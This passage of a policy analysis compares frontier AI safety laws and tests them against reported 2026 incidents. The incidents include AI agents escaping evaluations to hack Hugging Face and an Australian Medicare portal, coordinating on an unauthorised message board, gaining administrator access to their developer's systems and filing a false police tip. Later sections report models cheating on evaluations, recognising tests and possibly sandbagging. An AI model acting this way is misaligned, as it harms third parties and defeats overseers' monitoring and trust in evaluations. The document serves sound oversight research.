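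The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they meet the same legal duties in some other way. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They decide what level of risk is acceptable, as in California, but the Code requires them to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

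Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $36.5 billion in revenue, that is about $1.1 billion, roughly a thousand times California's cap. A fine of that size could deter a violation worth $100 million if the chance of detection was above about 9 per cent. The Commission can also demand access to a model, test it or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. None of the three American laws expressly allows a regulator to test a model.

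| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| **Training threshold** | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| **Public** | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model; redacted audit | Summary of training data; under the Code, shortened safety documents where necessary |
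| **Regulator only** | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Technical documentation on request; incident reports; under the Code, full framework and model reports |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
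| **Violations** | Missing document; false statement; unreported incident; broken framework | As in California, plus a missing or false ownership statement | Breach of the Act's duties, including the audit | Breach of the Act; misleading information; refusing access or an order |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for the ownership statement | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
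| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for the ownership statement | Attorney General | European Commission |
| **Outside check** | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | External evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |

The American laws also define an incident narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. California's July 2025 draft had no such condition, and New York's original bill covered incidents that merely increased the risk of serious harm. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. A report made after someone is hurt may be of little use. The EU's Code gives signatories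 five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model.

### When the public and the regulator get different accounts

A developer subject to these laws describes the same risks in its published framework and system cards, in confidential summaries and incident reports to regulators, and in statements to customers and investors. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn that a company whose descriptions differ may face claims under both the new AI laws and older laws on fraud, securities and consumer protection.

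The main example is Cruise, the driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. State and federal rules required it to report what had happened, but the public learned the full story only after California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed. It found the gaps between Cruise's public statements and the regulatory record large enough to support an allegation of deliberate deception.

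For a frontier developer with public shareholders, such a lawsuit could cost far more than $1 million, so the threat of one may do more than the state's fine to keep safety claims accurate. But investors can recover money only if the falsehood caused them a loss, and they can't compare two accounts without seeing both. The state laws exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public records requests. In the Cruise case, outsiders could not notice the difference until the regulator acted.

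The threat of legal action may also make public claims less informative. Cruise's executives had called its cars "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". The court allowed legal claims over "Level 4 autonomy" because an engineering standard defines the term, but rejected those over "fully driverless" because investors would have taken it to mean only that no safety driver was on board. Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public and to be careful with words such as "all" and "every". This is sensible legal advice, but if every developer follows it, the public will learn little from their statements.

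### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?*, November 2026.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

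The Accord is voluntary, including its deadlines. A company that misses one has broken a promise to the president, who can put pressure on it in other ways, but it doesn't owe a fine under the Accord. The promise could still become enforceable through state law. If a large developer writes into its California framework that an outside auditor will review its controls every year, it has to keep that commitment or publish a revision. Falsely claiming to have kept it could also violate the ban on false statements.

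### The argument over SB 53's design

The most damaging criticism of SB 53 is that it doesn't require anyone to check whether what developers publish is true. The experts Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 had recommended "trust but verify", but legislators removed the audits that would have checked developers' claims. Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but the San Francisco Public Press points out that the law gives the state no authority to review the redacted material. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the full documents.

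The lack of a minimum standard is nearly as serious. A developer can write an undemanding framework, follow it and never violate the law. SB 53 also gives rivals less reassurance than a common rule is supposed to, because each developer follows its own rule. A careful company may be confident that its competitor will comply and still expect it to cut corners.

Business groups argued that SB 53's revenue threshold leaves out small companies with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's own experts had advised against thresholds based on company size. A small developer that trains a model above the computing threshold still has to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. SB 53 also doesn't cover small models, an omission Newsom had criticised in SB 1047.

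Defenders reply that nobody yet knows enough to write a good minimum standard. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic's correction of its three-month testing interval supports this argument, since SB 53 would still have allowed that correction.

SB 53's narrow scope also has advantages. The law applies to a handful of rich companies, most of which already published frameworks, so they can comply easily. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote to legislators that without it developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. SB 53 still allows developers to dial back, but makes it illegal to do so secretly. A rival or journalist who reads the new framework can see which promise was removed. This is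 an improvement on a voluntary promise, which a company could quietly stop keeping.

Even a small fine may help. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, who criticised the gaps in SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that without any financial penalty companies would have "absolutely no reason to comply". A California lawsuit for lying about catastrophic risk would also embarrass a company, and Johnson's study of workplace safety suggests that bad publicity can matter more than the fine.

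Woodside defends the law as "evidence-generating policy". He argues that since nobody knows which harms AI will cause, the state should first collect information that helps it write better rules later. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 1, 2027. But developers have to report only incidents that meet the law's narrow definition, so a theft or loss of control that injured nobody may never appear in the summaries. A legislator who reads a nearly empty summary won't be able to tell whether little went wrong or whether developers had no duty to report what did.

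## How the rules performed in the 2026 AI agent incidents

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. A model that OpenAI used only internally drove most of the attack. The incident tested how the law applies to a dangerous event because it happened during a developer's own experiments and injured nobody.

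### Who found out, and when

According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, OpenAI had told the public that it kept its test sessions under strict control and constant oversight, and that robust monitoring and secure research environments would stop models from breaking out and doing damage. SB 53 doesn't provide for an inspector who could have checked these claims.

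In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. Bonta alleges this, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports it, based on the company's own technical report.

In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, the agents reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Bonta says the attack lasted about two and a half days, not six. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but affected nothing else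 that its customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had also been investigating. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk the company gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI found out only then that its agents were behind the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has a section on how the company detected the unexpected behaviour,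 while Bonta stresses that the company learned of its loss of control from the victim, days late. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI noticed that something was wrong but not that its agents had attacked another company.

The attack was detected mainly because the victim was a technology company that could recognise an attack by AI agents. No regulator found it, and a victim such as a library or a town council might not have noticed.

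OpenAI then published more than SB 53 required. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike and worked with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on an outside assessment of how the models had behaved. Until METR's findings appeared on August 26, the attack had looked like the work of one or two agents. Outside access therefore greatly changed the public account, but OpenAI had granted it voluntarily. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

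### Why the attack fell below SB 53's threshold

California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines in four ways:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
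| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

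The state is clearly right about the first three. The fourth doesn't require any injury, though it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception. The agents were being tested on hacking ability, which isn't obviously a test of whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion may not apply. The state could argue that hundreds of agents coordinating unnoticed had subverted OpenAI's monitoring, and that their attack on a real company showed an increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that getting past a technical barrier deceives nobody, and that any deception was aimed at outsiders. The state's reading is reasonable, but the wording doesn't require it.

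SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, because the legislature had tied most reporting to physical harm. A developer that wants to stay quiet will prefer this narrow reading. The rule failed before disclosure or penalties could apply, although the attack was the sort of near miss that Weil wants courts to punish severely.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, as Woodside does. It concedes that California must still make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. That is a large concession, because a law meant to generate evidence is seriously flawed if it generated none about the best-known AI incident of its first year.

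### What OpenAI asked California to change

On August 21, a month after admitting responsibility, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes its request that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law.

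OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

OpenAI's definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It also depends on what a model does rather than how many people it injures, so the state could act before a disaster. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The definition would leave that out because those systems don't belong to a third party, even though agents that control their developer's systems may be more alarming than agents that read someone else's files.

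OpenAI stood to gain from the proposal too. It had to improve its monitoring after the attack anyway, and the amendment would make its rivals pay for similar monitoring. The public would also gain, so OpenAI's interest isn't a reason to reject the proposal.

### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, in San Francisco Superior Court.

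The suit has two legal grounds. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing powerful models without safeguards to match, and fraudulently by misleading people about the models' safety. The second is public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. OpenAI could answer that the attack mostly affected one company, so the nuisance claim may depend on whether the court agrees that everyone else faces a continuing risk.

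The complaint makes no claim under SB 53. Its caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists the claims in more detail and includes none under SB 53.

Bonta might have been able to use the disclosure law, which penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk and failure to follow a published framework, whether or not a reportable incident has occurred. His allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies" seem similar to those violations. But the internal policies may not be part of the published framework, and a statement about secure test environments may not count as one about catastrophic risk. Even if it does, OpenAI could rely on the good-faith exception. A general law against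 misleading business practices avoids most of these arguments.

### Eighty incidents and a disputed subpoena

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. If all 27 are among those OpenAI admitted to, the public knew of about a third.

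The total is a poor measure of how serious the incidents were, because a trivial lapse might count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. But legislators would want a figure like this when deciding whether SB 53 is strict enough, and California obtained it through an investigation that began after a victim had gone public.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. By his account, it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Vinyas considers this "pretty damning" if true, because OpenAI was publicly promoting transparency at the time. The court has not yet decided whether it is true. Companies often dispute how much a subpoena entitles the state to see, and Bonta sued less than seven weeks after announcing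 a subpoena to OpenAI.

OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which a spokesperson said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases. The company said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so, but complained that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

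The complaint about being singled out is partly fair. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, and California has not included them in this suit. But if OpenAI told customers the problem was under control, the fact that other companies had the same problem is no excuse.

The suit could also discourage other developers from disclosing incidents. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents appears in the introduction to the complaint against it, and Bonta repeated the figure in a public statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A rival that has never counted its own losses of control has no such figure to disclose. In the terms of Kaplow and Shavell's model, the consequences of confessing have become worse, while the chance of detection for a developer that stays quiet may have hardly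 changed. Bonta could reduce this effect by treating cooperative companies visibly better, and his complaint about the subpoenas suggests that he didn't regard OpenAI as cooperative.

### What the older laws can do

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. As under SB 53, the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it instead counted every customer who received a misleading safety statement, a million customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion.

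Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the violations. He is seeking court orders that would make it stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. Such an order could change how OpenAI tests its models, which a small fine would not. However, Vinyas calls the requested order somewhat underspecified. A commenter on the same post doubts that the case will move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues.

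The older laws could apply to the attack because they didn't depend on legislators having foreseen it. A company can mislead the public about its testing whether its agents injure 50 people or nobody. But the words "unfair" and "nuisance" give a developer little guidance on how to contain its next model, and even less on what its rivals will do. The court may eventually say what the words require, but OpenAI may have trained several more generations of models by then. A deception claim also requires a misleading statement, so a company that had promised nothing about its test environments would have been harder to sue for deception. Lawyers will therefore have one more reason to recommend vague promises.

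Several states are now enforcing their own general laws in different ways. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14 in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Vinyas writes that most of the other states' suits treat the agent incidents mainly as something OpenAI hid from ChatGPT users, whereas California focuses on the people whose systems the agents attacked. Some states want more disclosure of incidents, and others want OpenAI to stop developing or evaluating new models until outsiders have verified its safeguards. If several of them win, OpenAI could face court orders that nobody designed to fit together.

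Enforcing any of these laws takes technical staff. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires would help judge whether OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas are complete, since a lawyer may not know which logs to ask for.

### The Australian Medicare portal

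In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

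Disclosure failed in this case, and detection may have failed before it. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it waited about three months to tell the victim. If it discovered the breach only in September, its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a government health system all summer. By July 29 the company was working with outside advisers to check how its models had affected third parties, so even a thorough review apparently took weeks to produce a warning.

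SB 53 would hardly have helped Australia. The breach caused no reported death or injury, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it. Even if it had, the report would normally have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the Australian officials who needed to know whether outsiders had seen patients' records. A duty to notify the victim would have helped Australia more than a duty to notify an overseas regulator.

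### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic looked for similar behaviour in its own models. On October 9 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

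In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

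Anthropic told the public about its own failures, apparently without any AI law requiring it. Detection was slow and depended on the developer, because the police had no reason to connect one spam message with an AI company. Again, no rule covered the incident. Even the amendment OpenAI proposed wouldn't cover a false tip, because it injures nobody and bypasses no security controls, but such a tip could still waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

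A private lawsuit may supply a penalty of sorts. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit groups cite the Philadelphia tip and the Medicare breach in a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege that the companies' models have acted without human control in many such incidents. The groups, which could not have sued under SB 53, ask for a court order but no fine.

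### The Midas Project's allegation

Only the earliest of these disputes directly concerned SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI was treating the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

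Disclosure worked because the framework and the system card were both public, so a small group with no special access could compare them and identify a possible breach within days. The rule was weaker because OpenAI had written the ambiguous sentence and was now interpreting it. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed, and Bonta's November lawsuit won't settle whether there was a breach because it makes no claim under that law. Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, someone would still have to establish how long GPT-5.3-Codex could work on its own, and the evidence for that came mostly from OpenAI.

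## What breaks when the regulator cannot observe the capability

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project depended on how long GPT-5.3-Codex could work on its own. A regulator could fail to find this out for several reasons. OpenAI might know the answer and withhold it, or it might be sincerely wrong. The tests might also mislead anyone who ran them, including the regulator.

### When only the developer knows

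Suppose two developers each claim that their model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. One spent $100 million making this true. The other saved the money, saw its model carry out such an attack in an internal test, and did not disclose the result. Both give the regulator similar documents with similarly reassuring scores. The regulator has no evidence that distinguishes them, so whether it fines neither, both, or one claim in five at random, the chance of fining a cheat (*p*) equals the chance of fining an honest developer (*q*).

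Honesty pays only if (*p* − *q*) × *F* is greater than the gain from cheating, where *p* is the chance that a dishonest developer is fined, *q* is the chance that an honest one is fined, and *F* is the fine. When *p* equals *q*, both expect to lose the same amount in fines, so raising *F* does not deter cheating. If cheating gains a developer $100 million and the regulator fines one claim in five, whether or not it is true, each developer expects to lose $200 million when the fine is $1 billion and $20 billion when it is $100 billion. The liar is $100 million better off than the honest developer in both cases.

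A large enough fine changes what safe and unsafe developers say, but in the same way. If the claim is worth $100 million in sales to each of them, both will make it when the fine is below $500 million, and neither will when the fine is above that. Economists call this pooling: all developers make the same statement or all stay silent, so the listener learns nothing.

The fine could deter only the liar if the claim were worth more to the honest developer. Suppose the claim brings the honest developer $150 million and the liar only $50 million, because the liar expects trouble that will drive customers away even if nobody can prove the claim was false. A fine of $500 million on one claim in five costs each of them $100 million on average, so only the honest developer makes the claim. But the claim could just as easily be worth more to the liar, since a model with a dangerous capability is often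 more useful for legitimate work too.

In practice *p* is usually a little higher than *q*, because an employee may talk or an accident may expose the lie. But if the difference is a hundredth of a percentage point, the fine must exceed $1 trillion to deter a gain of $100 million.

When a developer knows that its claim is false, it has internal test results that outsiders could in principle find. But outsiders who get access often get it on the developer's terms. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says it changed none of its conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat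 the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A favorable report is weaker evidence if the developer could have blocked an unfavorable one, even if it has never done so.

### When the developer does not know either

A developer that sincerely believes a false claim isn't lying, so a penalty for lying gives it no reason to act differently. California's SB 53 protects such a developer if its belief was reasonable. Even without that exception, a fine for false claims would do little to deter an overconfident developer, because the developer relies on its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose the fine is $1 billion and the regulator catches one false claim in ten. A developer that is 99 per cent sure of its claim expects to lose $1 million by making it. If the evidence justifies only 70 per cent confidence, the actual expected loss is $30 million, but the developer doesn't realise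 this.

The law can still punish a developer that skipped the obvious tests, but this doesn't help when a developer ran every test anyone had thought of and the model later did something none of them covered.

Lawmakers could drop the good-faith exception and fine every false claim that comes to light. A developer that knew it was only 70 per cent sure would then pay up to $30 million for a test that settled the matter. But some questions have no such test, and a developer that can't settle one will stop making claims about it. (It may also avoid looking for bad news that it would have to publish.)

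A claim that a model can't do something may also become false after release, for example if outsiders build a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools or divide a task into parts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that the best scaffolds built by outsiders in late 2024 improved the average success rate on a set of software engineering problems by almost 40 per cent, compared with the best model in a minimal scaffold. A developer that had tested its model with minimal tools could have made a correct claim at release that became false within a few months, even though the model hadn't changed. The gap has since shrunk, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the problems have become too easy to show their effect.

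A fine for the original claim would be pointless here, because nobody did anything wrong. A duty to correct the claim would be more useful, since a regulator can compare the date a developer learned of the new result with the date it told the public.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

A regulator might test models itself instead of relying on developers. But an AI agent can keep trying until the tester stops it, so its score depends on how much computing power the tester allows. The UK's AI Security Institute found that fixed limits can systematically understate what agents can do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 per cent across seven sets of tests, and that newer models benefited most.

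The effect can be larger in hacking. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in computing power brought a roughly equal improvement, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. One such increase improved results by up to 59 per cent. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the company Irregular, likewise concluded that evaluators need large budgets to understand recent models.

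The statement "our model failed the test" means little unless the developer also states the testing budget. A developer that wants a low score can stop testing early without falsifying anything, and an honest developer may stop early to save money. A budget fixed in statute would understate the capabilities of each new generation of models by more than the last. AISI says that it too may underestimate the most that models can do, partly because it often can't train them further and doesn't always build special scaffolds.

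Test results can also be too high. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or breaking its rules. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

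| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tests measure reliably |

If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the limit under METR's standard method and well above it under either of the other two methods. METR, the independent evaluator, considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research, but it had to rely on the general trend in AI and on benchmark scores that OpenAI, the developer, had supplied.

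Other models besides GPT-5.6 Sol have tried to cheat. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for cheating had attempted it in cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of test runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its figures as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases. Evaluators can't rely on asking the models, which didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read the records before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no cheating has inflated those results. But evaluators may not have time for this review just before a release.

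A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports that the model mentioned the possibility of a test in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one evaluation. It also cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test. The paper relates this to the "evaluation gap" described in the International AI Safety Report 2026, which means that pre-release results don't reliably predict a system's performance or risk in real use.

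Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, either in a single exchange or as episodes in which the model controlled a simulated robot step by step. Where their reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19 per cent of the single exchanges and 6 per cent of the robot episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes when it suspected a test and 39 per cent when it didn't. If suspicion caused this difference, tests would make the model look safer than it is. But the most obviously dangerous tasks may have aroused the most suspicion, and the model may have refused those anyway. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the "correct" response might be to refuse, but guessed that the test called for it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

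There is also little evidence that current models deliberately hide their abilities. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs of this and found none, although in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. Its monitors could have missed some cases. In AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, checks that used only a model's outputs largely failed to detect deliberate underperformance, and the more promising checks needed deeper access than outside evaluators often get. For now, a regulator with a limited budget should probably worry more about testing too little than about models that deceive it.

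That could change, and the change would be hard to notice. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A trustworthy model and an evasive one could have equally clean records. *p* would then equal *q* again, and the developer itself might not know which model it had.

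### A mathematical limit on testing from outside

Some rules cannot be enforced perfectly from test results, even when every result is accurate. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator that sees only a model's outputs can deter every provider that breaks a rule without deterring any that follow it.

In the model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn, up to a cap, depending on how its AI performs in testing. The regulator wants a menu that keeps rule-breakers away because they can't expect to recover the fee, but gives every compliant provider at least one profitable licence to choose. The same reasoning works with fines instead of licences.

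An AI service's "evidence distribution" is the pattern of results it would produce if testing went on forever. Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. The set is convex if any blend of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant, and closed if it includes its own boundary. A rule that demands more than 60 per cent accuracy satisfies this condition, because a service at exactly 60 is non-compliant. A rule that demands at least 60 doesn't, because the regulator would have to make entry unprofitable at every score below 60 but profitable at exactly 60.

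A rule that demands more than 60 per cent accuracy for both of two groups of people is closed but not convex:

| Service | Accuracy for group 1 | Accuracy for group 2 | Over 60% for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | No |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | No |
| A and B, chosen at random for each question | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| Model C | 70% | 70% | Yes |

Suppose the entry fee is $10 million. To keep out A and B, the regulator must make sure that neither can expect to earn more than that under any licence. A provider that alternates between them earns the average of what A and B would earn, so it can't expect more than $10 million either. But its results look exactly like those of Model C, a single model that follows the rule honestly. A menu of licences that keeps out A and B therefore keeps out C as well, and a menu that admits C also admits the provider that alternates between two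 failing models. Further testing doesn't help, because both services still score 70 and 70 after a million questions.

The alternating service may do no harm, since everyone who uses it has a 70 per cent chance of a correct answer, and that may be all the legislators wanted. The harm is clearer with dangerous capabilities. Suppose a law bans any service that completes 60 per cent or more of the test tasks in either biological weapons or hacking. One model completes 80 per cent of the biology tasks and 20 per cent of the hacking tasks, and another does the reverse. A service that alternates between them at random averages 50 per cent on both and passes. But somebody who wants help with a biological weapon may need only one good answer, and in three attempts has a seven in eight chance of reaching the model that is better at biology at least once.

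The difficulty arises when a model can fail in more than one way. A rule that requires a model to pass every item on a list usually isn't convex, although a rule about a single group's accuracy is. This is a problem for AI safety because a regulator will normally want a model to be safe in several fields at once, such as biology and hacking.

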